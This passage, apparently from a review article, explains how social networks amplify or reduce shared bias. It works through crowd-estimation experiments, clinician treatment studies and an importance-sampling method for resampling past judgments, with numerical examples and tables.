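They also proposed a polling method that uses people's perceptions. The pollster asks respondents what share of the people they follow hold a given view, instead of whether they hold it themselves. To choose respondents, the pollster picks random links in the network and asks the follower in each. This favors people who follow many others, and each of their answers summarizes many views, so a small sample can give a precise estimate.

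In the five-person network, the true figure is 20 percent. Polling people chosen at random would give an average answer of 60 percent, while polling people chosen through random links would give 40 percent. The remaining error comes from Ann's popularity and would disappear only if the people who said green had as many friends, on average, as everyone else. The method therefore works best for opinions that are not concentrated among the most popular people.

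### Influence that grows with confidence

People may also influence others more when they seem sure of themselves. In *Learning Whom to Trust*, Bontemps and Banerjee (2026) simulated 400 people in two communities who repeatedly chose between two options, one of which paid off more often. Each person learned from their own results and their neighbors', and was drawn toward the options that confident neighbors had just chosen. Confidence was higher after quick decisions and when a person strongly preferred one option. It did not depend on being right, so someone with a strong but mistaken preference was as influential as someone with an equally strong correct one.

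When this influence was close to zero, people learned slowly, and many groups had not reached agreement by the end of the simulation. At moderate strengths, between about 0.27 and 0.53 on the model's scale, people corrected early mistakes faster and usually agreed on the better option. When the influence was stronger, a chance lead for the worse option could persuade others, whose confident choices reinforced that lead until everyone agreed on the worse option.

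The change occurs near a threshold that Bontemps and Banerjee derived mathematically, a social influence strength of 0.67 for their standard settings. Below this threshold, a small lead shrinks each round unless people's own results support it, and above it the lead grows. Social influence multiplies a small lead by 0.6 each round at a strength of 0.4, and by 1.35 at a strength of 0.9. The threshold plays the same role as α*n*/4 = 1 in the model of the dot task.

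Contact between the communities determined how far an error spread. If a fraction Γ of the influence on each person comes from the other community, each round multiplies a small difference between the communities by 1 − 2Γ times the factor for a shared lead. The term 1 − 2Γ equals the factor 2*w* − 1 in the homophily example, since *w* is 1 − Γ. At a strength of 0.9, a difference grows by 8 percent per round if a tenth of the influence comes from the other community, but shrinks by nearly half if three tenths does. More contact therefore reduced polarization, but also made it easier for one community's mistake to spread to the other.

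In Bontemps and Banerjee's model, agreement on the wrong option was the most common outcome for 51 percent of the combinations of influence and contact they tried, and agreement on the better option was the most common for 24 percent. These percentages depend on the range of values they chose and do not estimate how often real groups go wrong. Their comparisons with one part of the model switched off at a time are more informative about the mechanism. Giving confident people more influence made agreement on the wrong option more common. Letting confidence affect how people learned from their own results made it less common, because confident people in the model revised their views more after a disappointing result.

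## Experiments in which networks reduced bias

In the dot experiment, people in networks became more biased than people who judged alone, but other experiments have found the opposite. In most of them, participants answer a question privately, see some of the others' answers, and then decide whether to change their own. *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) proposes that this can help because people whose first answers are nearly right tend to change them less, so the group's average moves toward their answers and therefore toward the truth.

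### Holding firm when nearly right

The explanation builds on a model by the statistician Morris DeGroot, in which people who see the average answer of their contacts move part of the way toward it:

new answer = *s* × own answer + (1 − *s*) × contacts' average

The self-weight *s* is 1 for someone who ignores other people's answers and 0 for someone who adopts their average. If everyone has the same number of contacts and people's self-weights are unrelated to their answers, repeated revision draws the answers together but leaves their average about where it started, so a shared bias remains.

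A group's average guess can move if some members yield to the group more than others. Suppose four people guess the number of coins in a jar that holds 100, and each then sees the average guess of the other three.

| Person | First guess | Error | Average of the other three | Distance from that average | Share of the distance moved | Second guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fay | 100 | 0 | 160 | 60 | 10% | 106 |
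| Gus | 130 | 30 | 150 | 20 | 20% | 134 |
| Hana | 160 | 60 | 140 | 20 | 40% | 152 |
| Ivo | 190 | 90 | 130 | 60 | 50% | 160 |
| Average | 145 | 45 | 145 | 40 | 30% | 138 |

The average guess falls from 145 to 138 because Fay, who is right, barely moves, while Ivo, who is furthest off, moves halfway. If all four moved 30 percent of the way, the average would stay at 145. If the percentages ran in the opposite order, from 50 for Fay to 10 for Ivo, it would rise to 152. In a group of *n* people who all see one another,

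change in the average = −[*n* / (*n* − 1)] × covariance of share moved and first guess

The covariance measures how strongly two quantities rise and fall together. Here it is 5.25, which gives a change of −7.

Becker and colleagues use the *revision coefficient* to measure people's tendency to hold firm when they are nearly right. It is the partial correlation between people's errors and the size of their revisions, controlling for their distance from their peers' average. A simple correlation would be misleading because people who are far from the truth are often also far from their peers, which gives them another reason to revise.

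In the example, Fay and Ivo are both 60 away from their peers' average, but Fay revises by 6 and Ivo by 30. Fay's revision is thus 12 below the average for that distance and Ivo's is 12 above, while their errors are 45 below and 45 above. Gus and Hana are both 20 away and revise by 4 and 8, so their revisions differ from their average by 2 and their errors by 15. The correlation between these differences is

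(2 × 12 × 45 + 2 × 2 × 15) / √[(2 × 12² + 2 × 2²) × (2 × 45² + 2 × 15²)] = 0.99

which is close to the maximum of 1. A negative coefficient would mean that the most accurate people gave way most readily.

### Networks of 40 people

Becker and colleagues tested the idea with 1,360 people recruited online. Some estimated quantities, such as the calories in a meal or the candies in a jar, and others estimated percentages, such as the share of people in a photograph wearing hats. More accurate answers earned more money. Everyone answered each question three times, and people in networks saw the average of their contacts' latest answers before the second and third attempts.

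The experiment had 13 evenly connected networks of 40 people, in which each person had four contacts. Another 320 people revised their answers alone. The table gives errors and spread in standard deviations of the first answers, so that different questions can be compared.

| | Average individual error | Error of the group's average | Spread of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly connected networks, first answer | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
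| Evenly connected networks, third answer | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Alone, first answer | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Alone, third answer | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.95 |

The error of the group's average answer fell in 12 of the 13 networks. With 40 people and a spread of 0.96, chance would typically contribute only about 0.15 to that error. Most of the original error of 0.70 was therefore shared bias, which a larger crowd would not have removed. Exchanging answers reduced the average's error by about a tenth. Individuals' errors fell by more, because their answers also moved closer to the group's average.

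The revision coefficient across all participants in networks was 0.25. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018), a dissertation that includes the same experiment, reports that the average improved more on questions where a network's coefficient was higher, with a correlation of 0.71. This supports the proposed mechanism, but the evidence is correlational because the researchers did not assign accurate people to hold firm.

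A person's error on one type of question barely correlated with their error on another (on average, 0.04 for quantities and 0.03 for percentages), so people in the networks were not simply following a few experts. If confidence explains why accurate people revised less, they must have had some sense of how good each guess was.

The benefit also depended on the shape of the network. In another 13 networks, one randomly chosen person was connected to all 39 others, who saw only that person's answers. When the central person's first answer pulled the group's average toward the truth, the error of the average fell from 0.56 to 0.32. When it pulled the average away from the truth, the error rose from 0.84 to 1.01. The central person would have a similar influence on the four coin guessers. If everyone moved 30 percent of the way toward what they saw, the average would rise from 145 to 154 with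 Ivo in the center, but fall to 136 with Fay in the center.

### Closer agreement without a better average

An earlier experiment had less favorable results. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, six questions about geography and crime, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. The students answered each question five times and earned money for answers close to the correct one. Between attempts, they saw the group's average answer for two questions, all 12 answers for another two, and nothing for the other two.

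Social information greatly reduced the spread of the students' answers but did not significantly reduce the error of the group's average. The students still became more confident. The truth also tended to end up closer to the edge of the group's range of answers, which could mislead an outsider who used that range to estimate the truth.

The coin guessers reproduce this pattern if all four move 30 percent of the way. Their guesses become 118, 136, 154 and 172, still averaging 145, and the range no longer includes the true number. The average squared error of individual guesses is again the squared bias plus the variance:

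before: 3,150 = 2,025 + 1,125

after: 2,430 = 2,025 + 405

The individuals' squared error falls by 23 percent, although the error of the average does not change. Becker cites a reanalysis by Farrell, which found that individuals in the Zurich experiment did become more accurate. The results of the two experiments therefore differ only for the average.

Becker attributes this disagreement to sample size. In simulations based on the Zurich data, experiments with groups of that size and number often failed to detect a real improvement. The error of the average did decline slightly in Zurich, especially when students saw the average answer.

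Lorenz and colleagues had a different explanation for that decline. Most students guessed too low while a few guessed far too high, so the ordinary average was much higher than a typical guess. When students estimated Switzerland's population density, which is 184 inhabitants per square kilometer, the geometric mean of their first guesses was 132, but the ordinary average was 2,644. Seeing such a high average could raise low guesses toward the truth even if accurate students held to their guesses no more firmly than anyone else. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (2022), Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 participants and likewise concluded that one cannot predict the effect of social influence from a network's shape without also knowing the distribution of first answers.

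This kind of drift probably does not explain the improvement that Becker and colleagues found. Their percentage questions produced no systematic skew, yet the error of the average estimate fell in all seven networks that answered them, by a mean of 0.10. In the six networks that estimated quantities, where skew was strong, the error fell by only about 0.04.

### Clinicians and chest pain

Centola, Guilbeault and colleagues (2021), in *The reduction of race and gender bias in clinical treatment recommendations*, tested whether the same kind of exchange could reduce a disparity in medical decisions. Each of 840 practicing clinicians in the United States watched a video of a patient with chest pain. The patient was either a white man or a Black woman, played by actors of similar age who wore identical clothes and followed the same script. Both videos came with the same abnormal electrocardiogram.

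The clinicians estimated the patient's chance of a major cardiac event within 30 days, for which the best answer was 16 percent, and chose one of four treatments:

- low-dose aspirin and a return visit in a week, which was unsafe
- low-dose aspirin and a stress test within two or three days
- full-dose aspirin and immediate referral to an emergency department, which guidelines recommend
- full-dose aspirin and urgent catheterization, an invasive procedure that the evidence did not yet justify

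In each of seven trials, one network of 40 clinicians judged the male patient and another judged the female patient, while 20 clinicians working alone judged each patient. Everyone in a network had four contacts and saw the average of those contacts' risk estimates, but not their treatment choices. The clinicians answered three times and earned $30 only if their final choice was the recommended treatment.

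At first, 22 percent of clinicians recommended emergency referral for the white man and 14 percent for the Black woman. In the networks, the figure for the woman rose to 27 percent, while the figure for the man did not change significantly. Among clinicians who worked alone, the figure rose by only three percentage points for the woman and one for the man, and a significant disparity remained.

Recommendations of the unsafe option changed similarly. Initially, 29.9 percent of clinicians chose it for the woman, 15.7 points more than chose the recommended treatment. For the man, the difference was two points. The networks reduced the woman's figure by 20 points, and by the end the figures for the two patients no longer differed significantly. Across both patients, unsafe recommendations fell by 11.8 points in networks and 1.6 points among clinicians working alone. Unnecessary catheterization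 became less common in networks but more common among clinicians working alone.

The rise from 14 to 27 percent is stronger evidence than the absence of a significant disparity at the end, because with only seven networks for each patient, a moderate difference could have gone undetected. Each patient also appeared in only one video, so some of the original disparity may have come from the particular actors.

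The type of information the clinicians exchanged may be as important as the exchange itself. Their first risk estimates were about equally accurate for both patients, so the disparity arose mainly when they chose a treatment based on those estimates. The networks passed on the estimates but not the biased treatment choices. In the dot experiment, by contrast, the count was of the biased choices themselves.

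Less accurate clinicians revised their risk estimates more, with a correlation of 0.66. Centola and colleagues call this correlation a revision coefficient. Their definition does not mention adjusting for distance from peers, so it is probably comparable to the unadjusted 0.41 from the earlier experiment. *Experimental evidence for structured information–sharing networks reducing medical errors* also found a positive coefficient among clinicians.

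### Anchors and political loyalties

*Anchoring* is the tendency for an arbitrary number to influence a later estimate. In *Experimental Evidence That Social Learning in Structured Information-Sharing Networks Corrects Anchoring Bias*, Isch and Centola (2026) studied it with 1,600 participants in 40 groups. Their preregistered experiment compared people in networks with people working alone.

*Social Networks Outsmart Cognitive Biases*, published by the researchers' own institution, the Annenberg School for Communication, describes an experiment in which participants saw a photograph of 246 pennies. They first said whether there were more or fewer pennies than an anchor number, then estimated how many there were.

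| Anchor | Typical first guess | Distance from 246 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 185 | 61 |
| 118 | 141 | 105 |
| 353 | 200 | 46 |

People tend to guess too low on this task, so the low anchor was harmful and the high one helpful. Exchanging guesses in networks weakened the bias toward the low anchor but strengthened the bias toward the high one, and accuracy improved in both cases. Errors fell by 22 percent in the networks but did not fall among people working alone.

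Both changes, which Isch and Centola describe as truth-seeking, were upward. If participants saw an average inflated by a few very high guesses, as in Zurich, that average could have produced both changes even if accurate people had no special influence. A task in which people usually guess too high would help separate the two explanations.

The most accurate participants in the experiment reported less confidence in their own answers and more confidence in other people's, which complicates the idea that accurate people hold firm because they trust themselves. Isch and Centola suggest that confidence in others may explain the improvement, because participants who had it took a more active part in the exchange.

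A network can reduce bias even when its members share the same politics. In *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* (abstract reproduced in MindBlog, 2019), Becker, Porter and Centola asked factual questions that tend to bring out partisan bias. Participants answered before and after seeing estimates from people with the same politics. These exchanges increased accuracy and reduced polarization.

### Stories from more than one source

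Networks can also preserve information that a single line of people would lose. In *Social Transmission along Multiple Pathways Promotes Information Fidelity and Reduces Divisiveness*, Neu, Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues (2025) had participants retell stories from memory over six generations. Some read one person's version from the previous generation, while others read versions from several people. Stories with several sources kept more of their information and became less divisive.

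Additional sources could help details survive retelling. Suppose people who read a detail include it in their own version 70 percent of the time. If each person reads one version, the detail survives in 12 percent of versions after six retellings. If each person reads three versions that lose details independently, and can pick up the detail from any of them, it survives in 68 percent.

Additional sources help less when people share a tendency to leave something out. If only 30 percent of the readers who see a detail pass it on, it survives in 7 percent of sixth-generation versions, even when each reader has three sources. With that many sources, a detail can survive indefinitely only if more than a third of the readers who see it pass it on.

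### Why the findings differ

The experiments differ in several ways at once, so no single comparison between them can identify the cause.

| Experiment | Who gives the later answers | What they see | Private first answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardy and colleagues, dots | New people | Count of two-way choices | No | More bias, but higher overall accuracy |
| Lorenz and colleagues | Same people | Average or full list of numbers | Yes | Closer agreement, no significant change in the average's error |
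| Becker and colleagues, even networks | Same people | Average number | Yes | Better individual answers and averages |
| Centola and colleagues | Same people | Average risk estimate | Yes | Smaller disparity in treatment |
| Isch and Centola | Same people | Peers' numbers | Yes | Weaker harmful anchor, stronger helpful one |
| Neu and colleagues | New people | Several stories instead of one | No | More information kept |

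Replacing people does not by itself make bias grow. In the earlier example, a wish for green raised the average guess for a picture with 50 green dots to 55. New people with the same wish would also guess 55 on average, and combining their guesses with their predecessors' average of 55 still gives 55, whatever the weights. The bias therefore stays the same size in every generation. Keeping the same people does not guarantee an improvement either, as the Zurich experiment shows. But replacing them does remove one source of correction, because newcomers have no earlier answer to defend.

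The form of the answer probably matters more. People who see a number can average it with their own and land between the two. But if they see a count, they may add it to their own impression as further evidence, as in the model of the dot task, and become more confident than the count or the impression alone would justify.

Accurate people may also have less of an advantage on questions with only two possible answers. Becker notes that confidence in such answers seems to go with accuracy only when the majority is already right, and therefore expected social influence to make wrong answers more common. In *The Crowd Classification Problem* (2022), Becker, Guilbeault and Smith found that exchanging views tends to enlarge the initial majority whether or not it is right, and that a vote can become less accurate even as the average estimate improves.

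The coin guessers show how that can happen. Suppose the question is whether the jar holds more than 132 coins. At first, Fay and Gus correctly say no. After the exchange, Gus's guess has risen from 130 to 134, so only Fay still says no. The average guess has moved closer to the truth, from 145 to 138, but the group has gone from a tie to a three-to-one majority for the wrong answer. Exchanging numbers doesn't always harm choices, though, since the clinicians made better choices after exchanging numbers.

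A private first answer gives people a position of their own before they learn what others think. In the experiment by Becker and colleagues, 83.5 percent of second answers lay between the person's first answer and their contacts' average, or matched one of the two. On average, these answers moved 37 percent of the way toward the contacts' average, including those that did not change. In the dot experiment, by contrast, people after the first wave saw the count before they saw the picture. But a private first answer is not enough to improve the average, since the students in Zurich also gave one and their average did not improve.

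Private answers can also help people who see them without having first given one of their own. In one part of *An Experiment on Network Density* (2019), 32 people in each group guessed using only their own information, and eight newcomers then guessed after seeing some of those answers. The newcomers were right 68.2 percent of the time when they had a 25 percent chance of seeing each earlier guess, and 72.5 percent of the time when the chance was 75 percent.

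The explanation best supported by the mathematics is that people's bias is related to how much they resist influence. According to the covariance formula, the average guess moves only if the people who yield most guess differently from those who yield least. If everyone is too high by the same amount, the average does not move. Averaging also cannot take a group outside the range of its first guesses, so four people who guess between 130 and 190 can never reach 100 by averaging.

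A network can therefore correct a shared bias if some members are less biased and resist changing their judgments. This may have happened in the partisan groups. In the dot task, by contrast, the payment gave everyone a reason to favor one color whether or not it was more common. The model also gives everyone the same weight α, so people who judge correctly are no less influenced by the count than anyone else.

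*Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* defines a question as tricky if people are likely to answer it confidently but wrongly, which is different from being difficult. In its experiments, a group's final accuracy depended strongly on how tricky the question was. Most of the learning occurred among people who admitted they were undecided, so confident people who were wrong were less likely to benefit.

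Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues (2026), in *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition*, measured how well a group's initial bias predicted its later errors. The 600 participants, in groups of four, estimated the temperature of a room over 25 rounds, on a scale without units. A thermometer always showed the right answer, but participants knew only that it might be unreliable. First guesses were 14 to 18 degrees too low on average, perhaps because many of the temperatures seemed implausible for a room.

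From the second round on, participants also saw one another's previous estimates. In groups that saw these estimates unaltered, the average bias shrank only from 17 degrees in the first round to about 12 in the last six. The group's average initial bias predicted a person's later error more strongly than the person's own initial bias did, with coefficients of 0.592 and 0.162 in an analysis that included both. Individual biases in opposite directions partly canceled out within a group, and the remaining bias was smaller but harder to correct.

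This result does not prove that the group's bias caused the later errors. People underestimated the temperature more in hot rooms, and each group's room stayed at the same temperature throughout. A large initial group bias may therefore partly reflect a room that members would have kept misjudging even without contact. Salahshour and colleagues also tested the average bias of the other three members alone, which predicted a person's later error, but not significantly better than the person's own bias did.

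The same experiment provides firmer evidence that errors do more harm when people share them, because it randomly assigned groups to different kinds of noise. In some groups, a computer altered each estimate separately for every person who saw it. In others, it altered the estimate once and showed everyone the same wrong number. In both cases, the alterations were never larger than five degrees, and people followed their peers about equally strongly. Yet 7.5 percent of participants who saw the same altered numbers ended up, on average, close to their peers but far from the truth, compared with 2.9 percent of those who saw separately altered ones.

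## How resampling past judgments works

When everyone in a network leans the same way, there may be no less biased members to pull the average toward the truth. Hardy and colleagues proposed changing what the next generation sees. Their method gives every past judgment a weight, draws a new set in which each judgment's chance of being drawn is proportional to its weight, and shows the next person a count of the judgments in the new set. It is based on *importance sampling*, a statistical technique for learning about one distribution from samples of another.

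### Estimating a fair die from a loaded one

Suppose a loaded die lands on six half the time and on each other face a tenth of the time. Its average roll is 4.5, while a fair die averages 3.5. Someone who has only the loaded die can still estimate the fair die's average by multiplying each roll by an *importance weight*:

weight = *p* / *q*

Here *p* is the roll's probability under the *target distribution*, the one the person wants to know about (the fair die), and *q* is its probability under the distribution that produced it (the loaded die). A six has a weight of (1/6) / (1/2), or 1/3. Every other roll has a weight of (1/6) / (1/10), or 5/3. In the long run, the weighted rolls average

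(1/2 × 1/3 × 6) + (1/10 × 5/3 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5)) = 1 + 2.5 = 3.5

As Owen shows in *Monte Carlo* (2018), a set of lecture slides, the same correction works for any quantity *f*, because *q* cancels:

Σ *q*(*x*) × [*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)] × *f*(*x*) = Σ *p*(*x*) *f*(*x*)

The left side is the long-run average of the weighted draws, and the right side is the average under the target distribution.

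Elvira and Martino (2021), in *Advances in Importance Sampling*, trace importance sampling to 1950, when physicists wanted to know how often nuclear particles penetrate a shield. Rare events are hard to study directly because they require so many draws. Owen calculates that estimating a one-in-a-billion probability to within about 10 percent takes about 100 billion ordinary draws. Importance sampling needs fewer because it draws from a distribution in which the event is common, then weights the results to correct for the distortion.

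The weights can correct only for outcomes that the available distribution can produce. If the loaded die never landed on 1, there would be no 1s to weight, and the estimate would be wrong no matter how many times the die was rolled.

### Estimating each person's bias

In the dot task, the available judgments come from people who want one color, and the target is the judgments that unbiased people would make. Weighting them requires an estimate of each person's bias and of the evidence in each picture. Hardy and colleagues obtained both from *item response theory*, which testing specialists use to estimate students' abilities and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers. Their version uses γ and β from the earlier model of the dot task:

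log-odds that person *j* says green about picture *d* = γ*d* + β*j*

with a separate γ for each picture and a separate β for each person.

To see how bias and evidence can be separated, suppose that people paid for green say green 73 percent of the time for one picture and 50 percent for another. People paid for blue say green 50 and 27 percent of the time for the same pictures. In log-odds, the first group is at 1 and 0, and the second at 0 and −1. The groups are 1 apart on both pictures, so if their biases are equally strong, each leans 0.5 toward its own color. The midpoints between the groups, 0.5 and −0.5, are the evidence in the two pictures. This calculation doesn't use the right answers, but it does need both groups. A later section explains why the model can't detect a bias that everyone shares.

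Hardy and colleagues refitted the model after every wave. It estimated each person's bias from that person's 16 judgments and, from the second wave on, the evidence in each picture from 224 people's judgments. When the two answers are about equally likely, the standard error of a person's estimated bias is about 0.5 in log-odds, which is larger than the average bias in the first experiment. The standard error for a picture is only about 0.13.

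Hardy and colleagues left the counts people saw out of the formula because they wanted a method that works even if nobody knows what those counts were. If high counts made someone say green more often across many pictures, the model will treat that effect as part of the person's bias. The weights therefore also correct for some of the bias inherited from earlier generations.

### Weighting a set of eight judgments

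Suppose eight people paid for green judge a picture with neutral evidence, and the model has correctly estimated that each has a bias of 0.5. Each says green with a probability of 0.622. That is *q* for a green judgment, and *q* for a blue one is 0.378. To find *p*, the method keeps the same evidence but sets the bias to zero, which gives 0.5 for either color. The weights are then

green: 0.5 / 0.622 = 0.80

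blue: 0.5 / 0.378 = 1.32

Blue judgments weigh more because these people make them less often than unbiased people would.

The next step is to *normalize* the weights, dividing each by the total for the eight judgments that people in the same network and wave made about the same picture. The results add up to 1, so they can serve as the chances of drawing each judgment. If five people said green and three said blue, the chance that a draw is green is

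(5 × 0.803) / (5 × 0.803 + 3 × 1.324) = 0.503

| Green and blue judgments | Green before weighting | Total weight of green | Total weight of blue | Expected green after resampling | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 50% | 3.21 | 5.30 | 38% | 7.5 |
| 5 and 3 | 63% | 4.02 | 3.97 | 50% | 7.5 |
| 6 and 2 | 75% | 4.82 | 2.65 | 65% | 7.6 |
| 7 and 1 | 88% | 5.62 | 1.32 | 81% | 7.7 |
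| 8 and 0 | 100% | 6.43 | 0 | 100% | 8.0 |

Resampling turns an even split into a mostly blue one, because four blue judgments from people who want green suggest that unbiased people would have said blue more often than green.

When everyone in the set has the same bias, the calculation multiplies the odds of green by e^(−β), here 0.61, which subtracts the bias from the log-odds. Evidence in the picture changes both weights but not their ratio, so the method does not push every count toward an even split. If the evidence favored green by 0.5 in log-odds, unbiased people would say green 62 percent of the time. People with a bias of 0.5 would say it 73 percent of the time, or about six times in eight. Resampling would turn that six-to-two split into 65 percent green.

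A target bias of zero suited the experiment because half of the participants wanted each color. In other settings, Hardy and colleagues suggest using the population's average bias as the target. If that average were 0.2 toward green, five green and three blue judgments would be adjusted to 55 percent green instead of 50. The adjusted count would then represent the wider population, including any bias it has.

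Resampling can prevent most of the amplification, but it cannot make people less biased than they would be alone, because it leaves the next viewer's own bias in place. In the model of the dot task, people with a bias of 0.5 call a neutral picture green 62 percent of the time when alone. That rises to about 71 percent in the long run when they see unadjusted counts, but only to about 63 percent when they see resampled counts.

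### Chance in the draws

For each new viewer and each picture, the computer draws eight judgments using the normalized weights. It draws *with replacement*, so the same judgment can come up more than once and others may not come up at all. The viewer sees an ordinary count out of eight.

Resampling adds noise. After five green and three blue judgments, the expected count is almost exactly four green, but the counts that viewers see have a standard deviation of 1.4. About 29 percent of viewers see six or more judgments for one color. A typical viewer's count includes judgments from only about five different people. Most of this noise comes from the random drawing, not the weights, since eight draws with equal weights would vary almost as much.

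The noise has a limited effect because each viewer gets a separate draw. Given the weight on counts from the first experiment, a count that is one standard deviation too high raises a viewer's log-odds of saying green by about 0.33. Across eight viewers, the average count has a standard deviation of only 0.5. If all eight saw the same unlucky draw, they would shift in the same direction, as participants did in the temperature experiment when everyone saw the same altered numbers.

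Some ways of drawing judgments are less noisy than independent draws. In *Comparison of Resampling Schemes for Particle Filtering*, Douc, Cappé and Moulines (2005) compared several methods that draw each judgment equally often on average, and proved that two of them never add more variance than independent draws.

- *Residual resampling* guarantees some of the copies. In the example, each blue judgment should appear 1.33 times on average and each green one 0.80 times. The method includes every blue judgment once and draws only the other five at random, which lowers the standard deviation from 1.4 to 0.9.
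- *Stratified resampling* lays the judgments end to end on a line, each with a length equal to its normalized weight. It then cuts the line into eight equal parts and picks a random point in each. If all the green judgments come first on the line, the viewer sees four green and four blue about 98 percent of the time. The result depends on this order, however.

### Missing judgments

If all eight judgments are green, no weighting can produce a blue one, because there is none to draw. This differs from the die that never lands on one, since everyone in the logistic model has some chance of saying blue, though in a small set nobody may do so. On a neutral picture, eight people all say green 2 percent of the time if their bias is 0.5, and 36 percent of the time if it is 2. The judgments needed for the correction are therefore most likely to be missing when the bias is strong.

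Missing judgments also leave some bias in the average result. Across all the sets of judgments that eight people with a bias of 0.5 might produce, an average of 62.2 percent are green before resampling and 51.6 percent after, against a target of 50. With a bias of 2, resampling lowers the share only from 88 to 62 percent. Elvira and Martino note that estimates with normalized weights are unbiased only as the number of draws approaches infinity. Skipping the normalization would not help here. If all eight judgments are green, their weights total 6.43, or 80 percent of eight, but the remaining 20 percent cannot go to blue judgments because there are none.

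The gap often closes by itself. In the model, people with a bias of 0.5 who see eight green judgments out of eight still judge a neutral picture to be blue 19 percent of the time. The chance that at least one of the next eight people says blue is therefore 82 percent, and there is then a blue judgment to resample again.

The usual check on a set of weights is the *effective sample size*, the number of draws from the target distribution itself that would give an equally precise average. The standard approximation is

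effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

For five green and three blue judgments, the effective sample size is 7.99² / 8.49, or 7.5, so the weighting loses the equivalent of half a judgment. This figure reflects only the unequal weights and differs from the effective number of judges in a correlated panel.

The last column of the table shows a flaw in this measure. The measure rises as the sets become more lopsided and reaches its maximum of 8 when blue is missing. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) explain in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* that the approximation depends only on the weights and does not reflect whether the draws are varied enough. After resampling, when all weights are equal again, it returns to its maximum even if all the draws are identical.

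A low effective sample size is still a useful warning. If seven people with a bias of 2 say green about a neutral picture and one says blue, the blue judgment has a weight of 4.19, which is 51 percent of the total, and the effective sample size is 3.4. If that one person clicked the wrong button, the mistake would make up about half of what the next generation sees. One remedy that Elvira and Martino review is to cap large weights. A cap of 2 would lower the blue judgment's share to 33 percent, which reduces the noise but leaves more of the original bias.

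### People with different biases

So far, everyone in the set has had the same bias. When biases differ, each person's judgments come from a different distribution, and the method becomes *multiple importance sampling*. Hardy and colleagues divided *p* by the probability that the person who made the judgment would make it. An alternative is to divide by the average of that probability across everyone in the set.

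Suppose four people have a bias of 1 toward green, four have none, and the picture is neutral.

| Judgment | Weight using the person's own probability | Weight using the group's average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Green, from a biased person | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Green, from an unbiased person | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Blue, from a biased person | 1.86 | 1.30 |
| Blue, from an unbiased person | 1.00 | 1.30 |

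When resampling uses individual probabilities, a blue judgment from someone who wants green weighs nearly twice as much as one from someone with no preference. Using the group's average instead gives all judgments of the same color equal weight.

Elvira, Martino and colleagues (2015), in *Generalized Multiple Importance Sampling*, ranked such schemes by variance. The group average is never noisier, and the two are equally noisy only when everyone's distribution is the same. A later survey, *Optimality in importance sampling* (2025), also describes the group average as the best choice among valid schemes. The proof applies to weights before normalization, so the advantage could be smaller or absent in sets of eight. The group average requires every person's probability for every judgment, but for eight people that takes almost no computing. Hardy and colleagues might have reduced the noise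 somewhat by using it, at least in networks whose members differed.

### Deleting judgments or adding outside ones

Deleting the judgments of biased people would be simpler, but in a like-minded network it would leave no judgments to show. It would also discard evidence, because biased people's judgments still depend partly on the picture. Suppose a picture leans toward either green or blue by 0.5 in log-odds. When a person with a bias of 1 toward green says blue, that judgment is 2.1 times as likely if the picture leans blue as if it leans green. For an unbiased person, the ratio is only 1.6. Judgments that people make against their own bias are therefore especially informative, and deletion would remove them.

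Resampling reduces the influence of particular judgments without silencing the people who made them. Before normalization, the average weight of a person's judgments is

*q*(green) × *p*(green) / *q*(green) + *q*(blue) × *p*(blue) / *q*(blue) = *p*(green) + *p*(blue) = 1

whatever the person's bias. Someone with a strong bias toward green makes many green judgments with low weights and a few blue ones with high weights. This explains why, when Hardy and colleagues checked how often the algorithm passed on each participant's judgments, they found similar rates for people with high and low estimated biases.

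Another approach is to bring in opposing views from outside the network or to change whom people are connected to. Outside views could supply a blue judgment when all eight people said green, which resampling cannot do. But someone must decide which views count as opposing and how many to add. Adding two blue judgments to every set of five green and three blue would produce a tie even if the picture had more green dots. Opposing political views may also provoke a reaction that guesses about dots do not. Hardy and colleagues cite Bail and others, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization. Resampled judgments might meet less resistance because they come from people already in the viewer's network, but the dot task cannot test this.

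### In a social media feed

Hardy and colleagues suggest that a platform could use the same weights to choose what appears in a person's feed. Suppose a reader follows eight people who mostly share conservative links. If the platform can classify links as liberal or conservative, it can estimate each person's leaning from what they have shared before. It would then show any liberal links the eight share more often than usual, and some of their conservative links less often. Every post would still come from someone the reader follows. If none of the eight ever shared a liberal link, the feed would not change.

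Drawing with replacement would repeat some posts in a feed, but a platform could avoid this by using the weights to decide which posts to show first. Adjusting displayed counts is harder, because if five of eight people endorsed a claim, reporting four of eight would be false unless the site explained the adjustment. In the experiment, participants did not know whether the counts they saw had been resampled.

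A platform would also have to allow for how often people share. If biased people post more, their judgments are too common in the feed for two reasons, and *q* must account for both. The weight then becomes

*p* / (*q* × chance that the person shares the judgment)

so a judgment from someone who shares three times as often as others gets a third of the weight it would otherwise have. The same principle applies to popularity, as in the earlier network of five friends, where dividing by each person's number of friends recovered the true share of green. Hardy and colleagues propose resampling as a possible remedy for such friendship-paradox effects as well.

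## Tests of resampling with people and in simulated networks

Hardy and colleagues tested resampling in two more experiments with the dot task and in simulations of larger networks. In their second experiment, in November 2021, everyone in a network earned money for dots of the same color, so the counts needed no translation.

The 2,464 participants, again from Mechanical Turk, each judged 16 pictures. Of the participants, 896 judged alone, 784 were in ordinary networks that showed unaltered counts, and 784 were in networks that showed resampled counts. Each condition had seven networks whose members were paid for green and seven whose members were paid for blue, and each network had eight waves of eight people. Both kinds of network started from the same first wave of people judging alone.

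| | Alone | Ordinary networks | Resampling networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose paid color | 54.0% | 56.7% | 54.5% |
| Correct | 57.4% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Judgments shown that favored viewer's paid color | | 56.4% | 50.8% |
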